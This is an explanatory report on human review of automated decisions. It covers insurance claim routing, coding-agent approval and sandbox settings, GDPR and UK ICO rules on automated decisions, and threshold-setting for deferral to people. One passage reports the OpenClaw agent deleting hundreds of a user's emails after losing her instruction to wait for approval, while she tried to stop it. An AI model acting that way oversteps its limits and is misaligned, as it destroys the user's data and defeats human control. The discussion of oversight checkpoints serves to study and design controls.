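# Human review and automated checkpoints: routing decisions to people and enforcing them in software

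## What routing, review, enforcement and record-keeping each do

In a human-in-the-loop system, software prepares a decision, and a person must make it or can still change it before it takes effect. Insurers use such systems to handle claims. Companies that sell AI agents also use them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, running commands and calling other software. Many human-in-the-loop systems decide some cases automatically and send the rest to people.

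Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person had to prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person had to authorise serious actions; and in machine learning, the person's answers helped to train the model. A customer who hears that a system has a human in the loop cannot tell which of these roles the person has. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that writers use this vagueness to present systems in the best possible light.

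### One claim, four jobs

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an imaginary customer, Laura, who loses 250 Australian dollars' worth of food when a storm cuts the power to her home in Adelaide for 20 hours. She files a claim online, and seven AI agents, which the insurer launched in July 2025 as Project Nemo, process it. They check that her policy covers spoiled food, that the weather matches her story and that nothing looks like fraud, and they calculate the payment. The last agent sends a summary to a claims professional, who decides on the payment. That final review comes less than five minutes after Laura files the claim.

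Routing, review, enforcement and record-keeping must all happen for the professional's decision to matter, and a system can do one of them well while failing at the others.

A routing rule first decides whether software or a person settles a case, and which person. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats when to call on somebody and whom to call as separate design questions. Under Nemo's rule, as Allianz described it in 2025, every payout goes to a claims professional. Allianz uses a different rule for German pet insurance. According to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software sends a claim to a human expert if it is uncertain, and in 2025 it processed 49.7% of claims with no person involved. Allianz uses "human in the loop" for its AI in general, to mean that designated people monitor the system and can step in. That may be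 a fair description of the pet insurance operation as a whole, but it does not mean that a person reviewed each claim.

In review, the professional reads the summary and judges whether Laura should get her money. The value of review depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that the reviewer stops. The same measure applies to a classifier, a program that sorts cases into kinds such as safe and dangerous. If the summary gave the power cut as 20 hours when it had lasted two, the professional would have to look for other evidence to see the mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes that search less likely. Baum and Laux (2026) conclude in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgement, is not overseeing anything, even though the process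 would halt without the click.

If the professional refuses the claim, recording the refusal in a file does not stop the payment. To stop it, the office needs a checkpoint, a point in the software that an action cannot pass until a stated condition holds. The condition might be a rule (no payout above the policy limit), a classifier's verdict or a person's approval. Enforcement means making a decision binding in this way, so that the action cannot happen without it. Allianz promises that a person makes every payout decision in Nemo, but it does not describe how the payment software enforces this.

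Computer security has long separated making decisions from enforcing them. The *PEP* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a policy enforcement point as carrying out access decisions that a separate decision point makes. Routing is separate from both. *Which Rules Matter Now?* (2026), which concerns software for selecting the policies relevant to a proposed action, states that this routing neither executes nor blocks the action.

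The fourth job is to record what the software proposed, who decided, what they decided, and whether the money arrived. The decision and the outcome need separate entries so that later readers don't mistake a failure for a refusal. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) gives this reason with a case from network security, in which an administrator approves a response and a firewall error then prevents it. Laura's bank could likewise reject an approved transfer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the system should record every decision whether or not the action goes ahead, since a log of completed actions would omit whatever the checkpoint stopped.

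Organisations often build these parts separately and never connect them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, documentation and governance tools for machine learning in production. The tools typically covered isolated parts of a system's life and rarely linked run-time events to the people accountable for them.

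### Routing without enforcement, and the reverse

Routing and enforcement are the easiest of the four jobs to confuse, because a good approval screen does both. Coding agents, however, have a separate setting for each. Lecture slides from UT Austin summarize these settings as two questions about what the agent can touch and when it must ask.

When an agent is told to ask a person before acting but has permission to act anyway, its decisions are routed but the routing is not enforced. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The agent could delete mail the whole time, and only her instruction prevented it. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step that condenses the agent's running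 transcript to make room. The instruction was lost in compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. In the exchange that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue sent messages from her phone for three minutes, ending with an order to stop in capital letters, and then ran to the computer to halt the agent by hand. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

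Written instructions have some effect. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on risky workplace tasks and found that putting the rules into the prompt cut violations from 95.3% of cases to 40.7%, with individual models ranging from 25% to 85%. Some of the remaining violations happened because the models could not see all the facts the rules depended on, so a model could break a rule while trying to follow it. The violation went through whether or not the model was trying to comply. Anthropic says in the manual for its coding agent, Claude Code, that written instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the surrounding program allows.

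The opposite case is a fixed block. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for the coding agent Codex, describes a setting in which the agent can only read files and never asks for approval. This setting suits unattended automated jobs, because the operating system prevents the agent from changing files without anyone having to step in. The drawback is the false stop, in which a checkpoint blocks a harmless action. For example, a read-only agent cannot correct a spelling mistake in a file or ask for permission to do so.

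An approval gate combines the two. In Codex's standard setting, the agent edits freely inside the project folder but needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. One line of configuration sends eligible requests to a second AI agent for review. The checkpoint then still operates, but no person reviews those requests. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, tested a prototype for running agents under declared limits. Its human checkpoints paused the work and requested approval as designed, but a script gave that approval in all 150 runs. This was a reasonable way to test the pausing, and they recorded it openly in the audit trail. A working checkpoint is therefore not evidence of human judgement, which can only be established from a record of who or what gave each approval. Codex can log whether each approval came from the user or from a configuration setting,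 but this logging is off by default.

Finally, a system can have neither review nor enforcement. Codex offers a full-access mode with no confinement and no approvals, which OpenAI labels dangerous and does not recommend. Claude Code has a comparable mode that skips permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In its manual, Anthropic tells people to use this mode only inside an isolated environment where the agent can do no damage, so that the environment enforces the limits instead of Claude Code.

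### Before, during and after the act

A person's power over an action also depends on when it applies. The simplest test is what happens if the person does nothing. Laura's payment waits if the claims professional must approve it first, but goes out if they instead have an hour to veto it. Baum and Laux call the first role a gate and the second a switch, and argue that they differ in kind. They object to a much-used scale of automation levels that lists the two as neighbouring steps, as if the second only gave the machine slightly more authority.

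They use "in the loop" only for the person at the gate and "on the loop" for the person at the switch. Mitchell and colleagues use "in the loop" far more broadly, for anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. A definition between these two is more useful for judging a working system. It counts people as in the loop for a case if they can still change the case before it takes effect, by approval or veto, which excludes someone who reads the file a week later.

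The power to interrupt fails most easily of these arrangements because it requires both enough time and a working control. Yue had a little time but no working control on her phone. In Baum and Laux's example, a car brakes by itself in an emergency, and the driver has no time to use the controls.

Review afterwards happens once a decision has taken effect, so it comes too late to stop that decision. The office may reclaim a mistaken payment, but mostly it learns something that changes how it treats later claims. The time since the decision was made doesn't matter. If an office holds a week's decisions until somebody has checked the batch on Friday, the checker can still stop any of them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists "post-execution review" among the common designs for agents, but in that design a person inspects the results before the agent commits them or continues, so the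 person may still be able to stop them from taking effect.

Baum and Laux identify one further position, in which a person sets the limits in advance and revises them based on the results. This position matters a good deal for systems that settle most cases without a person. For example, a driver who cannot interrupt the emergency brake may be able to adjust its sensitivity. Whoever writes a routing rule has the same kind of power over every claim that the rule does not send to a person.

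### The claims office

A hypothetical claims office that handles 10,000 claims a month illustrates the trade-off. For each claim, the software proposes a decision and attaches a confidence score, an estimate of how likely that decision is to be right.

| Confidence score | Claims a month | Share of proposals that are wrong | Wrong proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 1,500 | 12% | 180 |
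| Below 0.80 | 500 | 35% | 175 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 4.35% | 435 |

Scores are well calibrated when they match results, so that about 90% of the cases scored 0.9 are right. These scores are at least consistent with good calibration, since 88% of the proposals in the middle band, which runs from 0.80 to 0.95, are right.

The office could have its reviewers look at every claim, or it could set a threshold, the score at which software starts deciding cases without human review. With the threshold at 0.95, software settles 8,000 claims and people review the other 2,000. The automation rate, the share of cases settled without a person, is then 80%.

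When the reviewers see 2,000 claims a month, they catch 60% of the errors in those claims, but when they see all 10,000, they catch 15%. The drop represents approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests that are mostly harmless. The 15% figure is plausible, judging by one test on a different task, in which Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

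With the threshold in place, reviewers read a fifth of the claims, which contain 355 of the month's 435 errors, and stop 213 of them. The 142 errors they miss and another 80 in the automatic decisions take effect, for a total of 222. If reviewers read every claim, they stop about 65 errors, less than a third as many, and about 370 take effect.

That result depends on the assumed catch rates. If the reviewers could see all 10,000 claims and still catch more than 49% of the errors, full review would do better. The result also depends on the 1% error rate in the top band, which the office would not normally observe because nobody reads those claims. To check that rate, the office would need a random audit, in which people examine a sample of the automatically decided claims.

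A count of errors may be the wrong measure of control. Full review gives every claimant a decision from a person, though usually one who is barely reading. With the 0.95 threshold, 8,000 claimants get no decision from a person, and the 80 whose claims the software got wrong depend on whoever chose that threshold. It is unclear whether a person who sees fewer cases has more or less control over what the office does.

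## Deciding which decisions a person must make

The claims office automates any claim whose confidence score meets its threshold of 0.95. Some claims should go to a person even when the score is high, and the office has to identify them before it chooses a threshold. Otherwise, they will be automated whenever they score high enough.

Suppose three claims each score 0.98, and the scores are well calibrated, so each proposal has a 2% chance of being wrong. The software proposes to refuse a 400,000-dollar claim from a family whose house has burned down. It proposes to pay an elderly woman's storm claim into her son's account at his request, although nobody has checked with her. It also proposes to refuse a disability claim from someone who can no longer work, in a country that restricts decisions made by software alone. No reviewer would see these claims, because all three score above 0.95.

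### Consequence, authority and legal right

The house fire claim needs a person because a mistake would do so much damage. A 2% chance of wrongly refusing 400,000 dollars is an expected loss of 8,000 dollars, compared with 5 dollars for a 250-dollar claim like Laura's. It also matters whether the mistake can be reversed. The office can try to reclaim an overpayment, but a family that spends a year without the money may lose things that a late payment cannot restore. Another consideration is who bears the loss. The insurer loses money on a wrong payment, but it chose the software and the threshold, whereas a wrongly refused claimant had no say in either. An office could reasonably let software approve small claims and still send every refusal to a person, even if the software were equally sure of both.

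The storm claim needs a person because the mother's consent is missing. The software may be right about the coverage and the amount, but whether the money may go to her son depends on her, and a more accurate model would not change that. The same problem arose with Summer Yue's inbox. Even if OpenClaw was right about every email it deleted, she had told it to wait. Missing consent also affects who should get the case. Any competent reviewer can take a second look at the house fire, but a reviewer who approves the payment to the son without asking his mother still doesn't have her consent. The routing rule has to send the question to her or to somebody with the power to act for her.

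The disability claim needs a person, or at least the offer of one, because the law gives the claimant that right however accurate the software is.

*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) defines the risk of a decision as *R* = *I*(1 − *C*), where *I* is the severity of its impact, from 0 to 1, and *C* is the confidence that it is right. The formula separates Laura's claim from the house fire, but high enough confidence makes the risk low whatever the impact. If the house fire has the maximum impact of 1, a confidence of 0.98 gives a risk of 0.02, below Sarker's limit of 0.10 for automation. Sarker's routing rule therefore also bars software from settling any case with an impact above 0.75, however confident the software is.

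The rule also tests for authority, in a narrower sense than the mother's consent. For Sarker, authority means that the documents behind a decision govern the case, for example that they are still in force and apply in the right jurisdiction. Software that applies a repealed rule with high confidence would fail this test.

To test the effect of the extra conditions, Sarker simulated 10,000 decisions 200 times and compared the full rule with one based only on the model's confidence. Sarker adjusted the confidence-only threshold in each run so that both rules automated the same share of cases, about 44%. Matching the shares matters because any rule can look safer by automating less.

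| Result | Confidence only | Full rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of automated decisions that were wrong | 12.29% | 8.78% |
| High-impact errors per 1,000 decisions | 11.89 | 2.46 |
| Automated without adequate authority, per 1,000 decisions | 206.87 | 0 |

All of these data are synthetic, and the zero holds by construction, as Sarker acknowledges, because the full rule forbids automating cases without adequate authority. The lower error rate is also less impressive than it looks. The simulation calculates each case's chance of error from a combined confidence figure that includes authority. The full rule uses that figure directly, while the confidence-only rule uses just one component of it. Sarker also assumed perfect records of authority, which a real office would not have, and did not model what reviewers do with the cases they receive. The simulation illustrates that a confidence score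 carries no information about authority unless somebody includes it, but it cannot be used to estimate how many errors the extra checks would prevent in a real office.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces legal limits on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone. The main European rule today is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

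Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. According to Rijo, EU data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't object. The same authorities wrote in 2017 that the article still applies when a human review is only a token one.

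The prohibition does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits cover sensitive data such as health records, so they would protect the disability claimant but not the claimant with a fridge full of spoiled food.

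Article 22 of the GDPR often allows software to decide first. An insurer that could show that automation was necessary for its contracts might refuse a claim automatically and offer review by a person afterwards. That person could reverse the refusal, but no one would have reviewed it before it took effect.

An organisation that leaves people out of a decision altogether takes a large legal risk. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software temporarily suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Uber could lift a temporary suspension, but the driver had already lost the income, so the decision was only partly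 reversible. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final ruling. In Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the company calls the fine disproportionate and says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022.

### When the score is the decision

Uber's case involved software that acted on its own. Cases are harder when software produces a score and a person makes the final choice. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on one in December 2023, involving the German credit agency SCHUFA.

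The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her a broad outline of its method and her score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It refused to disclose which factors went into the score or how they were weighted, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts, according to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

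There was an obvious argument that Article 22 did not apply. SCHUFA granted no loans, and a bank employee had made the final choice, as Noguera points out in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*. Businesses had generally understood that a human step at the end kept a decision outside the article.

Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, which met one of the three conditions. To establish the effect on the person, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. It then read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the score. The Court reasoned that if scoring were only a preparatory step, people like OQ would be left without an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it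 did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court therefore held that producing a score is an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. According to the Court's press release, CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), such scoring is prohibited in principle, but national law may contain a valid exception, which the German court must check. In a February 2025 case, the Court also limited the use of trade secrecy. According to Rijo, an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and must put any claim of secrecy before the authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

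For a system designer, the ruling means that the last person to handle a case may not be the one who decides it. If the claims office bought fraud scores from another company and its staff refused nearly every claim with a bad score, the seller might be making automated decisions without meeting the claimants or even knowing it. Verfassungsblog notes that the same score can be a decision when one customer follows it blindly and only information when another weighs it against other evidence. Yet the seller has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data.

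The ruling also leaves a measurement problem, because the rate at which reviewers agree with the software shows how closely outcomes follow the score, which is what the Court cared about, but not whether the reviewers are thinking. In the office's top band, 99% of proposals are right. A conscientious reviewer and one who never opened a file would therefore both agree with the software about 99% of the time.

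### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

UK law is now more explicit that whether a decision counts as solely automated depends on what the reviewer does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

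The new articles also generally permit significant automated decisions in the UK if the organisation provides safeguards, whereas the EU prohibits them with listed exceptions. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that a UK business, unlike an EU one, can now justify such decisions by its own legitimate interests. The law firm warns that this would not necessarily have made Uber's process legal in the UK. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, where the organisation needs either explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

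The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The tests in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making) concern both the reviewer's powers and their conduct. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
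- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

They should do this for every person they make a decision about, and the organisation should record how they were involved. The draft's examples and explanations rule out several arrangements that a company might describe as having a human in the loop.

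| What people do | Meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|
| A manager reviews clocking-in data, then decides whether to warn an employee about lateness | Yes |
| Staff spot-check some of the system's decisions | No, because the other decisions get no check |
| Someone designs the system | No, because this happens long before any individual's case |
| Someone enters the data, and the system decides | No |
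| Bank staff look at an automated credit-limit decision only if the customer challenges it | No |

Under these tests, the decisions on all 8,000 claims that the office's software settles each month would be solely automated. Setting the threshold would not count as human involvement in any of them, and neither would a random audit. Refusing to pay more than the policy limit would probably not count as the software's own decision, because the ICO excludes cases where a system only applies a simple rule that a person has already set. Its example is a shop that accepts only certain payment cards.

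The articles apply only to decisions with significant effects, which the ICO says may include refusing insurance. Whether an effect is significant depends largely on the person. Losing 250 dollars could leave one household without groceries for a week but only inconvenience another. According to the draft, an organisation that cannot reliably identify who would be significantly affected should apply the safeguards to everybody.

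These tests are not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), published in August, reported that the ICO planned to issue the final guidance that summer, but as of early December 2026 there is no sign that it has. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Arnold & Porter expected the code to take effect in 2027 at the earliest. The code had evidently not appeared by November, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) carried an article on what to expect from it.

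### Real review for some people and none for others

The best evidence of how organisations fare against these tests comes from recruitment. Between March 2025 and January 2026 the regulator, the ICO, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers that used automated tools to assess job applicants. *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, concludes that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the study cannot show how common this problem is among all UK employers.

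Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions. They told hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to pick the candidates for the next stage by hand. But the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* explains that the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

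In the chapter's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and is trained to review all of the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject each one.

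The manager in this example has the access, authority and instructions to review everyone, but the score determines who gets the manager's attention. The order in which the manager reads has become an unwritten routing rule that steers candidates away from review when the system has judged them unfavourably. As a result, red candidates do not get the real decision from a person that green candidates get.

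An average review time can hide how little attention rejected candidates get. Suppose a manager spends 200 minutes on 100 applications, an average of two minutes each, which sounds tolerable. If 30 green candidates get six minutes each, the other 70 share the remaining 20 minutes, or about 17 seconds each. An organisation that wants to know whether its managers are really reviewing applications has to look separately at the people it turns down.

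The ICO says employers can either give every candidate at a given stage meaningful review or accept that the tool is making decisions and provide the legal safeguards. The second option is more honest than a cursory review. Some employers may already be close to it. The chapter cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

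### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the official text (European Commission, *Article 14*), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system at all, and stop it safely.

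Article 14 does not generally require anyone to use these abilities on a particular case. A company could comply and still let the system settle most cases, provided that a capable person could step in. The article leaves open whether awareness of automation bias does much to reduce it in reviewers.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is the exception. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law here requires approval before every action, as a checkpoint would. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, even though a wrong match in these areas could seriously harm someone.

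None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules without changing the wording of Article 14. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, confirms that these dates are fixed and warns companies not to count on another extension. Systems already on the market by then will generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The listed areas include pricing for life and health insurance, so an office that only settles property claims may fall outside them.

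### Are the tests too vague or too costly?

Businesses have some reason to complain about rules like these. No court or regulator has specified in numbers how strongly a lender must draw on a score, or how many seconds a person must spend on a case for it to count as a review. The ICO's case study makes clear how the rules treat red candidates, but not amber ones, some of whom get a review. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* calls the draft guidance "relatively dense" and points to the many scenarios and decision points it has to cover. When the European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, it acknowledged that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

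Reviewers also cost money. If a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing the 8,000 claims that the office now automates would take about 1,333 hours a month, the work of eight or nine full-time staff. The ICO accepts that employers buy recruitment tools to reduce human labour.

Guidance can reduce the uncertainty that vague rules create. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* finds the UK draft particularly helpful because it explains terms the legislation doesn't define. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) counts the cost to organisations of becoming familiar with the guidance, but argues that it gives them more certainty. The EU's delay leaves time for technical standards, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that authorities will presume a system compliant if it follows them. A company can also avoid much of the UK uncertainty by treating doubtful decisions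 as automated and providing the safeguards. Borderline cases are mostly a problem for companies that want credit for human involvement but can't show much of it.

The safeguards also remove most of the objection about cost, at least in the UK, where a company can use them without needing one of the EU's exceptions. Suppose 2% of the 8,000 claimants contest the software's decision and each case takes a reviewer half an hour. That comes to 80 hours a month, a small fraction of the time needed to read everything.

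Much of this saving comes from leaving claimants to find the errors. Claimants the software overpays have no reason to complain, so those errors stay hidden. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that people in financial difficulty, people with certain disabilities and children may be less able to understand or challenge an automated decision. An office that relies on appeals will probably hear mostly from claimants with the time and confidence to appeal.

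## Setting the threshold between automatic and human decisions

After the claims office has picked out the claims that need a person whatever their score, it still has to choose a threshold for the rest. It has used 0.95 so far. The right threshold depends on what reviews and mistakes cost and on how many mistakes the reviewers stop, so the same threshold can be too low for one office and needlessly high for another.

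### When a review pays for itself

Suppose that each review takes 10 euros' worth of staff time and that a wrong decision does 300 euros of damage on average. A claim should go to a person when the errors that review prevents are worth more than the review costs. Let *e* be the chance that the software's proposal is wrong, *k* the reviewers' catch rate, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. On average, a review prevents a loss of *e* × *k* × *L*, so it pays when

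*e* × *k* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *e* > *c* / (*k* × *L*).

If the reviewers catch 60% of errors, the break-even error rate is 10 / (0.6 × 300), or about 5.6%. If they catch only 15%, it is 10 / (0.15 × 300), or about 22%.

| Confidence score | Share of proposals that are wrong | Loss prevented per review at a 60% catch rate | Loss prevented per review at a 15% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
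| 0.95 or more | 1% | €1.80 | €0.45 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 12% | €21.60 | €5.40 |
| Below 0.80 | 35% | €63.00 | €15.75 |

At a 60% catch rate, review saves more than it costs in the two lower bands, which the office already reviews. At 15%, a review in the middle band costs 10 euros and saves only 5.40, so only claims scoring below 0.80 are worth reviewing. If the software's scores are well calibrated, the same software should have a threshold of about 0.94 when reviewers catch 60% of errors and about 0.78 when they catch 15%.

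The catch rate also depends on the threshold, since it falls from 60% to 15% when the office's reviewers read all 10,000 claims instead of 2,000. Reviewing every claim costs about 211,000 euros a month, counting both the reviews and the errors that remain. That is more than the 130,500 it would cost to leave everything to the software, while reviewing 2,000 claims costs 86,600. An office that measures its catch rate while reviewers are overloaded will conclude that most review is pointless, even though the same people might do well with fewer claims. It should measure the catch rate at the workload the new threshold would create.

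Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a version of the rule that allows for this. Review is worthwhile when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the chance that the software is right and *r* is the chance that the result is still wrong after review. Suppose the office's reviewers catch 60% of errors but also wrongly change 2% of the correct proposals. The break-even error rate then rises from 5.6% to 8.6%. If these reviewers read the 8,000 claims in the top band, they would stop 48 errors and create about 158 new ones.

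Lonkar concludes that no single threshold suits every kind of case, because the cost of an error varies. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, a claim on which a mistake would cost 30,000 euros is worth reviewing unless the software's confidence is above 99.94%. If a mistake would cost less than about 17 euros, review costs more than it saves, even when the software's proposal is certain to be wrong.

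The threshold therefore depends on whose losses *L* includes. An insurer that counted only its own losses would treat a wrongful refusal as a gain, so the formula would favour automating refusals.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

In a study of machines that read printed characters, Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections (refusals to answer) and correct readings. In 1970 Chow published the rule that researchers now call the reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the classifier receives one penalty for a wrong answer and another for abstaining. The best strategy is to abstain whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for abstaining.

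With the office's prices, under Chow's rule the office would send a claim to a person if the chance of an error in the automatic decision exceeded 10/300, or 3.3%. This is the cost rule with a perfect reviewer. The price of sending a case to a person is the same for every case, so the rule doesn't account for how well the reviewer handles that kind of case.

Chow's rule also relies on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between wrong classifications and rejections, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. An office needs separate tests to determine whether it can trust its scores.

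Learning to defer replaces the fixed price with an estimate of how well the person would do on each case. Suppose the software is wrong on 15% of burst-pipe claims and on 15% of claims with suspicious invoices. The reviewers know a lot about plumbing and catch 80% of the errors in the first group, but they are poor at spotting forgeries and catch only 10% in the second. These claims all score 0.85, so the reject option treats them alike, even though a review saves an average of 36 euros on a burst-pipe claim and only 4.50 euros on a suspicious invoice. A system that has learned this difference would send the burst-pipe claims to the reviewers and decide the invoice claims itself.

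It might also send the invoices to someone else. A fraud specialist who charges 25 euros and catches 70% of the errors would save 31.50 euros per claim, so the higher fee would be worth paying. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers this situation, where the system can answer or choose among several experts, human or machine, each with its own cost.

To train such a system, developers need a loss function, a formula that penalises bad choices. If the system answers, the penalty depends on whether the answer is right. If it defers, the penalty reflects the drawbacks of using the expert, which can include the expert's mistakes. The penalty jumps abruptly when the system switches between answering and deferring, which makes it very hard to minimise directly. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a smoother substitute and proves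 that minimising it also minimises the original penalty. The resulting system adapts to a particular expert, with the aim of doing better than either the model or the expert alone.

The prediction model may also have to change. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, argue that a model should make up for the person's weaknesses instead of minimising its own average error. A model that was excellent on forged invoices and mediocre on burst pipes could serve the claims office better than one with a higher overall score.

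These methods need examples of the expert's decisions, which are expensive to collect. Charusaie and colleagues designed ways to choose which cases to show the expert so that fewer examples are needed. When staff change, a rule that has learned one reviewer's weaknesses may suit the next reviewer badly. Mozannar and others also proved in 2023 that finding the best combination of a linear classifier and a deferral rule is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every such problem (cited in Muric and Minton, 2026, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*). Many offices will reasonably prefer a simple threshold on a score, provided they measure how well their reviewers do on either side of it.

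### Two thresholds, and limits on both

A confidence score does not show whether the software proposes to pay or refuse a claim. Let *p* be the probability that the claim should be paid. At *p* = 0.97 the software proposes to pay, and at *p* = 0.03 it proposes to refuse, but its confidence is 0.97 in both cases. The office's single confidence threshold of 0.95 therefore corresponds to two thresholds on *p*. The software pays automatically at 0.95 or more, refuses automatically at 0.05 or less, and sends everything in between to a person.

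The two thresholds need not be symmetrical. If a wrong payment costs 300 euros, a wrong refusal costs 3,000, and the catch rate is 60%, the software should pay automatically when *p* is above about 0.944 and refuse automatically when it is below about 0.006. An office that wants a person behind every refusal can remove the lower threshold.

Muric and Minton studied where to place the two thresholds when an office can review only a fixed number of cases. If all errors are equally serious, the scores are calibrated and the reviewers are perfect, then reviewing a case with score *p* raises the expected number of correct decisions by *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. That gain is largest at 0.5, so the reviewers should start with the cases closest to 0.5 and work outwards until they reach the limit.

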